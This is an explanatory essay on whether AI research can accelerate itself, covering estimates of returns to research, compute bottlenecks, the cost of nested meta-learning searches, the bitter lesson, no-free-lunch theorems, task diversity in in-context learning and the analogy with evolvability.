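A rival explanation is that the speedup came from new training methods rather than from AI systems doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also found an acceleration at that time on three of the four measures it examined. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models sped up similarly about a year later, so Anthropic may have adopted the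 same methods late. This would also explain why the speedup shrinks when METR includes other developers. METR accepts that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has kept the rate high since.

Code output also provides evidence. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that this implies coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. If a researcher used to spend half the day coding, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, making coding instant would only double code output, because the other work would then fill the whole day. An eightfold rise would be impossible under those assumptions. But the extra code may be worth less. One commenter on Kwa's argument reports testing more product ideas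 than before but finding good ones about as often.

A doubling of a company's speed does not show that its gains compound. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's progress as roughly linear both before and after the break. This fits a one-off gain, though slight acceleration could be hard to detect in a year of noisy data. When calculating that superintelligence could arrive within a year, Cotra explicitly assumes that the acceleration compounds.

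### When research speeds itself up

Research accelerates by itself if research output rises faster than new ideas get harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a number r for the balance between the two. Suppose that each doubling of the efficiency of AI software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research effort as the last. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling efficiency doubles the research effort. The time T that each doubling takes then changes by

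$$\frac{T_{\text{next}}}{T_{\text{last}}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

Progress speeds up if r > 1, which is equivalent to ε > 1 in the economic model described earlier, with ε = 2 − 1/r. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before if r is 2, and twice as long if r is 0.5.

A common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency triples in a year while inputs double, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or 1.58. If inputs quadruple instead, r is 0.79. Both growth rates are hard to measure, and estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found a value of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software,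 with a median of 1.2. The past estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* fall short of the threshold without further feedback loops.

### Experiment compute as a bottleneck

The calculation assumes that more AI researchers produce proportionally more research. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million of them sharing today's chips might mostly wait in a queue. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. The following table compares two assumptions, with labour and compute equally important at the start and compute held fixed:

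| Increase in research labour | Output if labour can partly replace compute | Output if it mostly can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | just under 2 times |

The middle column is the square root of labour, and the last is the harmonic mean of labour and compute. With the harmonic mean, research on fixed hardware could never go more than twice as fast, however good the AI researchers were.

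The data don't settle whether research labour can readily replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used figures on staff and computing from four AI companies. Labour could readily replace compute in one version of their model, but not in another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. AI researchers could get round the bottleneck by choosing experiments better or running smaller ones, and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality. These remedies work less well if an idea has to be tested near full scale.

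Some ideas pay off only at scale, so part of the measured gain in efficiency came from running new algorithms on ever larger amounts of compute. That part would stop if hardware were fixed. In Davidson's invented example, a company's new methods look 3.3 times as efficient when tested at the new, larger scale, but 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale. Davidson considers the effect small, but in this example it would cut the estimated growth rate by about a quarter and lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, below the threshold of 1.

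Recent evidence from Anthropic somewhat supports the expectation of acceleration. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This suggests that better methods matter more than enormous final runs. But the figure excludes the compute used in the experiments that led to those methods, and companies have kept buying chips, so nobody has yet observed AI research speeding up on fixed hardware. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute. Davidson also wants them to publish efficiency gains measured at constant compute, which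 would allow a much better estimate of r.

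## What nested loops cost, and the bitter lesson

An outer loop can judge a change to a learner only by letting the learner learn, so every trial uses up an inner run. Suppose that people stack L outer levels on top of a learner, that each level tries n candidates, and that one inner run costs c. The total is then

$$C = n^{L}\,c$$

If each level tests 100 candidates and each inner run takes one GPU-hour, one outer level takes 100 GPU-hours, two take 10,000 and three take a million. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At that price, two levels cost $15,000 to $30,000 and three cost $1.5 million to $3 million, even though one GPU-hour is a very short training run.

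Wu and colleagues point out that even gradient-based meta-learning can take thousands of times as much compute as training one network, because it can need thousands of outer updates and each one repeats a whole training run.

Researchers therefore seldom stack several levels, and most economise even on one. Chips differ a lot, so only the large differences in this table mean much:

| Search | Chip-hours | Main economy |
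|---|---|---|
| VeLO | about 2.9 million | small models, but complete runs |
| Zoph and Le's architecture search | 270,000 to 540,000 | small images |
| Disco103 | about 123,000 (TPU cores) | gradients through only 20 updates |
| Lion | about 72,000 | small tasks, at most 20 minutes each |
| Celo2 | 4.5 | tiny images, an outer update every 50 steps |

### Cheaper trials and what they distort

The simplest way to save compute is to use proxy runs, which are shorter or smaller than the runs people care about. Wu and colleagues showed that on a bowl-shaped loss, looking only one step ahead gives the best step-size schedule if the gradients have no noise or the bowl is equally steep in every direction. When gradients are noisy and the steepness varies, as in most neural networks, short runs bias the schedule. In the team's experiments, a fixed step size tuned by hand easily beat outer loops that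 looked ahead 100 or 1,000 steps.

Correcting the bias doesn't always help much. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) describes tests on training runs short enough for the outer loop to cover in full. On small tabular datasets, covering the whole run gave much better results than looking a few steps ahead. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it made little difference, perhaps because the loss has many local minima that are about equally good.

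Several of the earlier searches had a similar problem. In AutoML-Zero, short training runs favoured shrinking step sizes, and in the Lion search, programs often overfitted to small tasks. The bacteria had a version of this problem too, because a mutation that broke a gene beyond repair did as well as the seven-letter duplication until the next deadline.

Small models can also mislead because fewer of their settings work well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried to predict the loss of a language model with 268 million parameters from models with 4 to 34 million. They could not fit a reliable trend with four or 16 combinations of settings per size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher would need 37 tries on the smaller model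 and 10 on the larger to have a 95% chance of finding at least one good setting. A small proxy model therefore needs more runs, and a search that skips the extra runs may pick a method that did well only because its settings happened to be good.

Human researchers have made the same mistake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from fairly small models that developers should increase model size much faster than training data, and early language models were trained on too little data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that, if developers had been following this advice, correcting it made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute.

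Some good ideas also look much less impressive at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. A search on tiny tasks would still have found the transformer, but it could easily miss an idea that helps only large models.

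Choosing the small runs well saves some compute. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) describes a search that looks for good settings within each range of compute and predicts the missing results. In simulations on existing experiments, it recovered the trend with a tenth of the compute needed to search all ranges at once. But trends that fit the available data about equally well can still diverge at much larger scales.

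A shared population avoids the multiplication. In the simulated worlds of Frans and Witkowski and of Lu, Towers and Foerster, every genome carries the numbers for all the levels, so each generation tests them all at once, but selection on the higher levels is weak. Architecture searches sometimes share weights between candidates to avoid training each one separately. A candidate's score then depends partly on how well it works with weights that also have to suit the other candidates.

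Another way to save compute is to update the outer loop during the inner run. Moudgil and colleagues explain that VeLO's evolution strategy made one update per complete run. Celo2's outer loop makes one every 50 steps, or 40 in a run of 2,000. Such frequent updates give the outer loop a short horizon unless a method like PES corrects for it, and PES adds noise. A system can also tune its own settings during a single run, as Xu, van Hasselt and Silver's agents did with their discount factor. That needs no separate search, but what the outer loop learns is fitted to that one run.

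Computing gradients through the learning process provides more information per run than trial and error, which gives only one score. Testing Disco103's 754,778 meta-parameters one at a time would take at least that many runs, while a single gradient calculation covers them all. But the computer has to store or recalculate each learning step the gradient passes through, and every step has to be differentiable, so gradients can't be used for searches over programs like the one that found Lion.

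### When a search repays its cost

If a search costs C_search and saves a fraction f of the compute in each later run, the break-even rule from the bowl example gives the number of runs needed as

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{search}}}{f \times c_{\text{run}}}$$

where c_run is the cost of one run without the improvement. Take a saving of 20%, which is only an illustration and not a measured figure. VeLO's search used about as much compute as ten GPT-3 trainings, so it would need 10/0.2 = 50 runs of that size to repay itself. Celo2's 4.5 GPU-hours would need 22.5 GPU-hours of training, or less than a day on one chip.

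The total compute of the later runs matters here, not their number. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so 50 such runs add up to roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵, and developers have trained single models with more than that. A 20% saving that held at frontier scale could therefore recover even VeLO's training compute in one run. The bigger problem is that Rezk and colleagues found no general saving when they tested VeLO.

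An optimizer can also save steps without saving time. Celo2's orthogonalization makes each step take about 1.3 times as long, so Celo2 has to cut the number of steps by more than 23% to train faster than a simpler optimizer. If it cut them by 20%, training would still take 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times as long.

Savings from different improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that several improvements together made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains gave 21.7. If the logarithm of every gain shrank by the same proportion, a 20% saving would become about 14%, and VeLO would need 72 runs instead of 50 to save the same amount of compute.

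Neither break-even figure includes failed searches or researchers' time. If only one search in ten produces a usable optimizer, that optimizer has to make up for all ten searches, so a break-even point of 50 runs rises to 500. For Celo2, researchers' time almost certainly cost more than the compute, since 4.5 GPU-hours cost at most $13.50 at Denain and Wu's prices.

Developers should also measure the saving against the best available alternative, which at 1.3 billion parameters is Muon, not AdamW.

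### Two readings of the bitter lesson

A search can be worth the compute it uses and still be a worse use of that compute than training a larger model. AI researchers often discuss this choice in terms of *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation work best in the long run, by a large margin.

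Sutton's explanation is that researchers usually work as if the available computation were fixed, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. This helps at first, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and the built-in knowledge eventually stops helping and gets in the way. In 1997, a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. Sutton also cites speech recognition and computer vision, two of Clune's examples. Sutton says search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit, and wants developers to build in only "the meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity for themselves.

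On one reading, close to Clune's first premise, meta-learning is the next step in this history because an outer loop uses computation instead of human work to design learning methods.

On the rival reading, the outer loop is an unnecessary complication, because gradient descent on a large network is already a general method that scales. Extra compute should then go into a larger network or more data. The essay doesn't settle which reading is right. Sutton uses "meta-methods" for methods that discover things about the world, which include ordinary gradient descent, so the term doesn't refer specifically to meta-learning.

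The cases support each reading in part. DiscoRL is the best example for meta-learning, because its rule improved with more games and compute and beat hand-designed methods on games it had not trained on. Learned optimizers fit the idea badly. VeLO relied on scale and failed on large models, while Celo2 did better with a tiny fraction of the compute because it had more human knowledge built in. Sutton does expect human knowledge to help in the short run, but his essay gives no time limit, so a defender of meta-learning could use this point to explain away almost any failure.

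Language models are the strongest evidence for the scale reading. Developers trained them on a simple objective with more and more text, and the models learned to learn from their context without a separate search for a learning algorithm. The two readings are closest in this case, because scaling up an ordinary learner produced a meta-learner.

Gundlach and colleagues provide further evidence that scale matters. In their reconstruction of progress between 2017 and 2023, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gain in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale. People found both improvements, and both help more at larger scale. Together, the other improvements they tested increased a small transformer's efficiency less than tenfold. However, the reconstruction extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters.

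### Spending on search and spending on scale

If a developer spends a share x of a fixed budget on search, the final run gets only 1 − x of it. To come out ahead in that run, the search has to multiply the run's efficiency by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-x}$$

Spending half the budget on search is worthwhile only if it at least doubles efficiency. Denain and Wu estimated how three AI companies actually divide their research and development compute, using disclosures from two stock-market listings and an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

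| Company | Share spent on final training runs | Gain in efficiency needed to justify the rest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | 9.6% | 10.4 times |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 8.1 times |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 4.4 times |

The last column, calculated from the formula, is a harsh test because it counts everything outside the final runs as search, including synthetic data and models that the companies never released, and ignores what later models gain from the same experiments. Competitors can also copy a successful idea without repeating the search. The split shows that these companies don't put all their compute into the largest possible run, but it doesn't show which use of compute is more effective.

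A direct test would give two teams the same total compute. One would run an outer loop and then use the result to train a model, and the other would train a larger model with a standard method. None of the studies described here made that comparison at a scale that would matter to a frontier developer.

### What Sutton thinks now

Sutton doesn't recommend simply scaling up today's language models. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he treated them as both an example of the lesson, because they use massive computation, and a counterexample, because they also depend on human knowledge (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). Two months later, he told reporters in Shanghai that such models use energy and compute very inefficiently (金, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, 2026).

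Sutton's alternative includes meta-learning. The abstract for his talk *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent that learns continually and adjusts a separate step size for every weight as it learns. Because these adjustments happen during the inner run, they don't require repeated complete training runs. Sutton admitted at MIT that reliable continual learning doesn't exist yet and that he therefore had no large-scale examples to show.

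In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Patel questioned whether the bitter lesson would apply when AI systems do AI research. The essay contrasts human effort, which is hard to scale, with computation, which keeps growing. If AI systems do the research, the supply of careful, specialised design would grow with computation too. Sutton replied that the lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and might not apply to the next 70 years. Detailed design by AI systems would then be another way to use compute, and developers would have to compare its benefits with those of a larger training run.

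## What the task distribution allows learning to learn to gain

More compute lets an outer loop test more candidates, but what it learns helps on later tasks only if they resemble the ones it trained on. The no-free-lunch theorems describe the extreme case, in which tasks have nothing in common and no amount of compute helps.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, looks back on two results from the 1990s. The first, which Wolpert published in 1996, is about learning from labelled examples. If every possible way of labelling the cases is equally likely, all learners have the same expected error on cases they haven't seen, at least under common ways of scoring errors, such as counting mistakes. Wolpert and Macready published the second in 1997. It concerns methods that search for the input x at which a function f(x) has the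 best value. For any two search methods A and B,

$$\sum_f \mathbb{E}[\Phi \mid f, m, A] = \sum_f \mathbb{E}[\Phi \mid f, m, B]$$

where Φ is any measure of performance after m different inputs and the sum runs over every possible function. A method that beats random search on some functions must therefore lose by just as much on the rest.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the first result with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds and has to predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four possible answers, all equally likely. The table shows how many of its two predictions would be right:

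| Prediction | Truth: bad, bad | Truth: bad, tasty | Truth: tasty, bad | Truth: tasty, tasty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| bad, tasty | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| tasty, bad | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| tasty, tasty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every prediction gets one out of two right on average, whatever the first six bowls were like.

### Why past tasks don't help in such a world

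The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to meta-learning, where an outer loop keeps whichever learner did best on many past tasks. Wolpert shows this with two imaginary professors, Smith and Jones, who each choose a search method for every problem they get. Smith's choices have usually won so far, but predicting who will win on the next problem is itself a learning task with a yes-or-no answer, so the theorem covers it too. Averaged over all possible patterns of wins, betting on Smith does no better than betting on Jones.

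The same happens with the oatmeal. Suppose there are 100 people, and every combination of their tastes is equally likely. Even with complete records for 99 of them, all four combinations of answers for the last person's two untasted bowls are still equally likely. An outer loop trained on the 99 would still get one out of two right on average, and adding more meta-levels wouldn't change this.

Past tasks help slightly if we assume instead that all tasks come from a single unknown distribution and that every such distribution is equally likely. There are 256 ways to label eight bowls as tasty or bad. After we see one person's complete record, the chance that the next person has identical tastes rises from 1/256 to 2/257. The other 255 labelings remain as likely as one another, even those that differ from the record by a single bowl. The outer loop could therefore benefit from exact repeats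 of old tasks, but not from similarities between tasks.

### What real tasks share

The usual reply is that real tasks are nothing like this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that giving every labelling the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since no number of examples would then help predict the next one. Schurz (2023), in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, likewise objects that the theorem depends on one particular assumption that is unfavourable to learning from experience.

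Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe compressibility as a property that real tasks share. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Almost all possible data is random noise with no short program. For example, at most one string of bits in 512 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress real datasets by far more than that.

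They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to sequences of numbers that needed longer formulas, and GPT-2 favoured simple sequences even when its weights were random. In another test, they arranged rows of tabular data, on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on adverts, as if they were pixels, and networks designed for images still learned to predict the labels well. A broad preference for simplicity therefore seems useful in very different fields.

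Even a moderate preference for simple explanations breaks the tie in the oatmeal example. Suppose the first six bowls were all bad, the simplest explanation, that all eight are bad, has a probability of ½, and the other three possibilities have a probability of ⅙ each. Predicting "bad" for both remaining bowls then gets 1.33 right on average, compared with 0.67 for predicting "tasty" for both.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) uses a preference for short programs to argue against the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert replies that this only assumes one set of probabilities and shows that some learners do better under it. Knowing that the world isn't uniformly random isn't enough to choose a learner, because the learner's preferences have to match the way the world departs from randomness. That much is right, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that Wolpert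 hasn't justified the assumption that it is uniformly random either.

They conclude that a weaker claim still holds without it. Any learner that relies on data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. So no outer loop can find a learning rule that is best at everything. But a rule could still be best at nearly everything people want to learn, so the theorems are a poor argument against meta-learning in general. They do imply that any gain must come from something the training tasks share with later tasks.

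### How much related tasks can save

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, calculated how large the gain can be. In the model, a learner gets n tasks from one distribution and several examples of each. All the tasks can use the same features. In reading handwritten characters, for instance, it always helps to ignore small rotations and shifts. The number of examples needed per task then scales as

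$$m = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

Here a is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already knew the right features, and b reflects how complicated the possible sets of features are. The tasks can share b because examples of any task help to find the features, but they can't share a, which covers what is specific to each task.

With a = 50 and b = 5,000, the numbers are:

| Tasks | Examples per task | Examples in total |
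|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| 10 | 550 | 5,500 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 55,000 |
| 10,000 | 50.5 | 505,000 |

In this model, the gains from learning to learn level off rather than compound as the number of tasks grows. The first 100 tasks cut the number of examples needed per task by a factor of about 50, but adding more can at most halve it from there. Each task still needs at least 50 examples, however many tasks there are.

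The formula leaves out constant factors and the accuracy required, so the actual numbers would differ. Baxter also proved that, for one class of networks, no method can do much better in the worst case.

The learner also needs enough tasks to guarantee that its features will work on new ones. Baxter's upper bound on the number of tasks needed grows with the number of weights that produce the features, so it would be enormous for a modern network. In practice, far fewer tasks can be enough. Baxter and a colleague trained a network with several hundred thousand such weights on 400 Japanese characters, and its features also worked for about 2,600 characters it hadn't been trained on.

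Testing many candidates is less of a problem than having few tasks. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if the best of 100 million models is picked using 20,000 held-out examples, its score on them will almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. But an outer loop that has to work on new tasks needs many tasks as well as many examples. DiscoRL learned from 57 Atari games, and with that few tasks the same kind of bound would allow a gap of tens of percentage points.

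Baxter's guarantee also applies only to the average error across new tasks. If that average is 5%, up to a tenth of the tasks could have an error of 50%. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks from a different distribution.

### How many training tasks are enough

Researchers have measured the effect of the number of training tasks most precisely for in-context learning. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained small transformers on linear regression. Each task has eight hidden weights, and each output is the weighted sum of eight input numbers plus noise. The transformer gets up to 16 examples in its prompt and predicts each output from its input and the examples before it.

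The transformer could succeed in two ways. It could memorise the training tasks and work out which best fit the examples, which is ideal if only those tasks ever occur. Or it could estimate the weights from scratch with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that is ideal when the weights can take any values.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like memorisers and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Training on more examples of the same tasks brought them closer to ridge regression, even on new tasks, but only above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, it made them more like memorisers and worse at new tasks. Extra compute can therefore make meta-generalization worse if the tasks are not varied enough.

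The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 weights to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. This is encouraging because the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights, so a learner doesn't have to see most of it.

A transformer that memorised its training tasks would have had a lower training loss than the ones that learned the general method, so their success on new tasks depended on training not finding the solution with the lowest loss. Changes that helped a small transformer fit its training tasks, such as adding layers, raised the threshold. Weight decay lowered it but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

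Variety can also make training faster. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on three related kinds of prediction at once. Its loss fell sooner than when it trained on any one alone. They attribute this to structure the tasks share, and prove the effect in a simplified model.

### Outside the training distribution

The new tasks in the 2023 experiments came from the same range as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead kept part of the range out of training. Each task had ten weights, which they treated as a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained transformers on directions within a certain angle of a fixed direction, then tested them on all directions, including the one opposite the fixed direction.

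When the angle was below about 120°, the transformers did well within the training region and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135°.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because in ten dimensions a region of 120° contains about 94% of all directions, and one of 135° contains more than 99%. However, transformers trained within 45°, a region containing less than 1% of all directions, did somewhat better on distant tasks than a learner that could only choose among directions in its training region.

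On familiar tasks with only a few examples, the narrowly trained transformers beat least squares, a standard general method, because training had already narrowed the range of likely answers. Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 transformers, varying the number of tasks as well as the angle. When there were too few tasks, the transformers memorised them. With many tasks from a narrow region, they could learn new tasks only within that region. They generalised everywhere when the tasks were many and widely spread.

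Kwon and colleagues studied training tasks that leave out some directions completely. Suppose there are three input numbers, and each training task depends on the first, the second or both. In their simplified model, the learner can handle any new mixture of the first two, but it fails on tasks that depend on the third because it has learned to ignore that number. The training tasks in this model must cover every direction for the learner to handle all tasks, but the 2025 experiments suggest that this isn't always enough. Transformers trained on tasks from a narrow region around one direction still failed elsewhere, even though those tasks varied somewhat in all ten dimensions.

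These results suggest a general reason why learned learning algorithms fail on new tasks. An outer loop keeps whatever scores best on its training tasks, and a method that exploits the peculiarities of those tasks will usually outscore a general one. Failures on other tasks don't count against a method because the outer loop never tests it on them. This explanation fits VeLO, which failed on models much larger than those it was trained on, and the version of DiscoRL that was trained on 57 grid worlds and then did badly on Atari.

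The exact thresholds apply only to small transformers and simple mathematical tasks. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them. Kwon and colleagues cite a study of language data in which in-context learning generally worked only on data similar to the training data.

### Whether generated tasks lift the limit

A task generator can supply as many tasks as the outer loop has compute for. In Baxter's formula, this makes b/n as small as anyone likes but leaves the term *a* unchanged. The tasks may still be too alike, however many there are. For example, a generator that only mixes old tasks would never produce one that depends on the third number.

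The relationship between generated and real tasks can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose no kind of task is more than r times as common in real use as it is among the generated tasks. Then

$$\text{average error on real tasks} \;\le\; r \times \text{average error on generated tasks}$$

If the error on generated tasks is 1% and r is 10, the error on real tasks is at most 10%. If r is 1,000, the inequality gives no useful bound. If the generator never produces some kind of real task, no value of r is large enough. More training can lower the error on generated tasks, but r depends entirely on the generator, so the generator becomes the limiting factor.

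POET's limit was easy to see because it could vary only a few kinds of obstacle. A language model that writes environments as code can in principle express any task, but r depends on which tasks it tends to write. The most general generator would run random programs, with short ones more likely. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that a preference for short programs makes general learning possible if the world has some structure, and that nobody has to specify what kind. In theory, such a generator removes the limit, because it would eventually produce every task that a computer can represent. In practice, a task whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long would come up only about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts.

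Moving the limit can still be very useful. Baxter notes that a person still has to choose the set of options that an outer loop searches, but that this is often far easier than choosing the right option. It may likewise be easier to write a program that generates varied games than to design a good rule for learning them. Gaspard's rerun of DiscoRL's discovery procedure gives this some support, since a rule learned on randomly generated games also helped on human-designed ones.

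A further outer loop could improve the generator by measuring how well learners trained on its output do on real tasks and adjusting that output. The loop would need enough real tasks to learn from, and they would have to resemble later ones.

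## Where the analogy with biological evolvability holds and fails

An outer loop can use only what its training tasks share with later ones, and natural selection is limited in the same way. Selection acts in present environments, but a lineage is evolvable only if its new variants are useful in later ones. According to *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016), evolvability is to evolution what generalization is to learning. Some researchers think the match is close enough to apply results from one field to the other.

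### Evolution as a learning algorithm

Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that evolution can learn in the sense of learning theory, by acquiring knowledge from past experience and using it to direct later behaviour. A neural network can do well on new tasks if they share regularities with old ones. This counters the traditional objection that selection can't prepare a lineage for an environment it has never encountered.

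The argument depends on whether selection improves solutions directly or improves a model that generates them. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) describes the first as simple optimization and the second as learning. In biology, the model is development, which turns genes into bodies. *Intelligent design without a creator?* (Extended Evolutionary Synthesis) gives the example of limb length. If each limb varies independently, a taller animal needs several mutations, and an animal with only some of them may be worse off. If the limbs vary together, one mutation can lengthen them all. Selection can strengthen the connections between genes that make traits vary together, much as training strengthens connections in a neural network.

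Part of the match is exact. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, set a standard equation for selection beside Bayes' rule for updating beliefs:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} \propto x_i\, f_i \qquad\qquad p^{\text{new}}(H_i) \propto p(H_i)\; p(E \mid H_i)$$

The discrete-time replicator equation multiplies a type's share of the population, x_i, by its fitness, f_i, just as Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a hypothesis, H_i, by how well it predicted the evidence, E. If two types start with equal shares and one is twice as fit, it makes up two-thirds of the next generation. Likewise, a hypothesis that starts at ½ and predicted the evidence twice as well as its only rival rises to ⅔. But the replicator equation only changes the shares of types that already exist. It has no mutation, so it can't explain how a lineage comes to produce better variants.

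In a 2009 model by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, described in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), an organism is a function from conditions to responses. Mutation produces variants of this function, and selection keeps those whose responses agree more often with an ideal function. Vitaly Feldman proved that evolution in this model can reach exactly the functions that can be learned by an algorithm that receives no individual examples, only estimates of how well each of its guesses correlates with the right answers. The equivalence still holds if the ideal function changes gradually, according to *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010). However, these papers call a function "evolvable" if evolution can reach it in a reasonable number of generations. The theorem therefore shows that evolution is a kind of learning, but not that it gets better at learning.

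### Gene networks that overfit

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, looked for that improvement in a simulation. Each organism had a network of genes that turned an embryo's gene activity into an adult resembling an insect. The adult had four parts, each with two useful forms, such as front wings or no front wings. Eight of the combinations were possible targets. Three took turns as the target during evolution, and the other five were for testing.

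Mutations altered the embryo's gene activity and, much more slowly, the connections in the network. A mutation survived only if it raised fitness in the current environment. When the target changed every two generations, the network evolved a compromise that matched none of the three targets. When each target lasted four million generations, the network could produce only the first. At 40,000 generations per target, it could produce all three and occasionally three new members of the class.

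More evolution did not always help. With 20,000 generations per target, the network's fit to the three old targets kept improving, but its fit to the whole class improved at first and then got worse. This is overfitting, so Kouvaris and colleagues tried the usual remedies. Random noise in the targets delayed the decline, and a cost on strong connections prevented it. A cost that favoured fewer connections worked far better. Fitness was then

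$$\text{fitness} = \text{match to target} - \lambda \times \text{cost of connections}$$

With λ at 0.22, the networks produced all eight members of the class, including one that no other condition had produced. When Kouvaris and colleagues froze the connections and let only the embryo's gene activity evolve, the organisms from this condition adapted faster to new targets than those from the others. With λ at 0.4, the penalty was so high that the networks learned nothing.

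This result answers one objection to the evolution of evolvability. The simulation had a single lineage, so there was no lineage selection, which was essential in the bacterial experiment. A network with fewer connections immediately needed less maintenance, and it also happened to generalise.

But it generalised because the researchers had built the targets from independent parts, which suits a network with few connections. If wings were useful only together with a tail, the same penalty on connections might remove one that the organism needed. Every test target was also a new combination of familiar parts. Kouvaris and colleagues accept that a preference for simple networks does not guarantee generalisation.

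### MAML and evolvable networks

Gajewski, Clune and colleagues (2019), in *Evolvability ES*, link evolvability to a particular meta-learning method called MAML. It looks for starting weights θ from which one training step gives a low loss on many tasks:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\Big[L_{\mathcal{T}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

If mutation and selection replace the training step, the goal becomes a genome that has a good solution to each task among its mutants. Evolvability ES searches for such a genome by maximising how much the mutants' behaviour varies:

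$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\big(B(\theta+\epsilon)-\mu\big)^2\Big]$$

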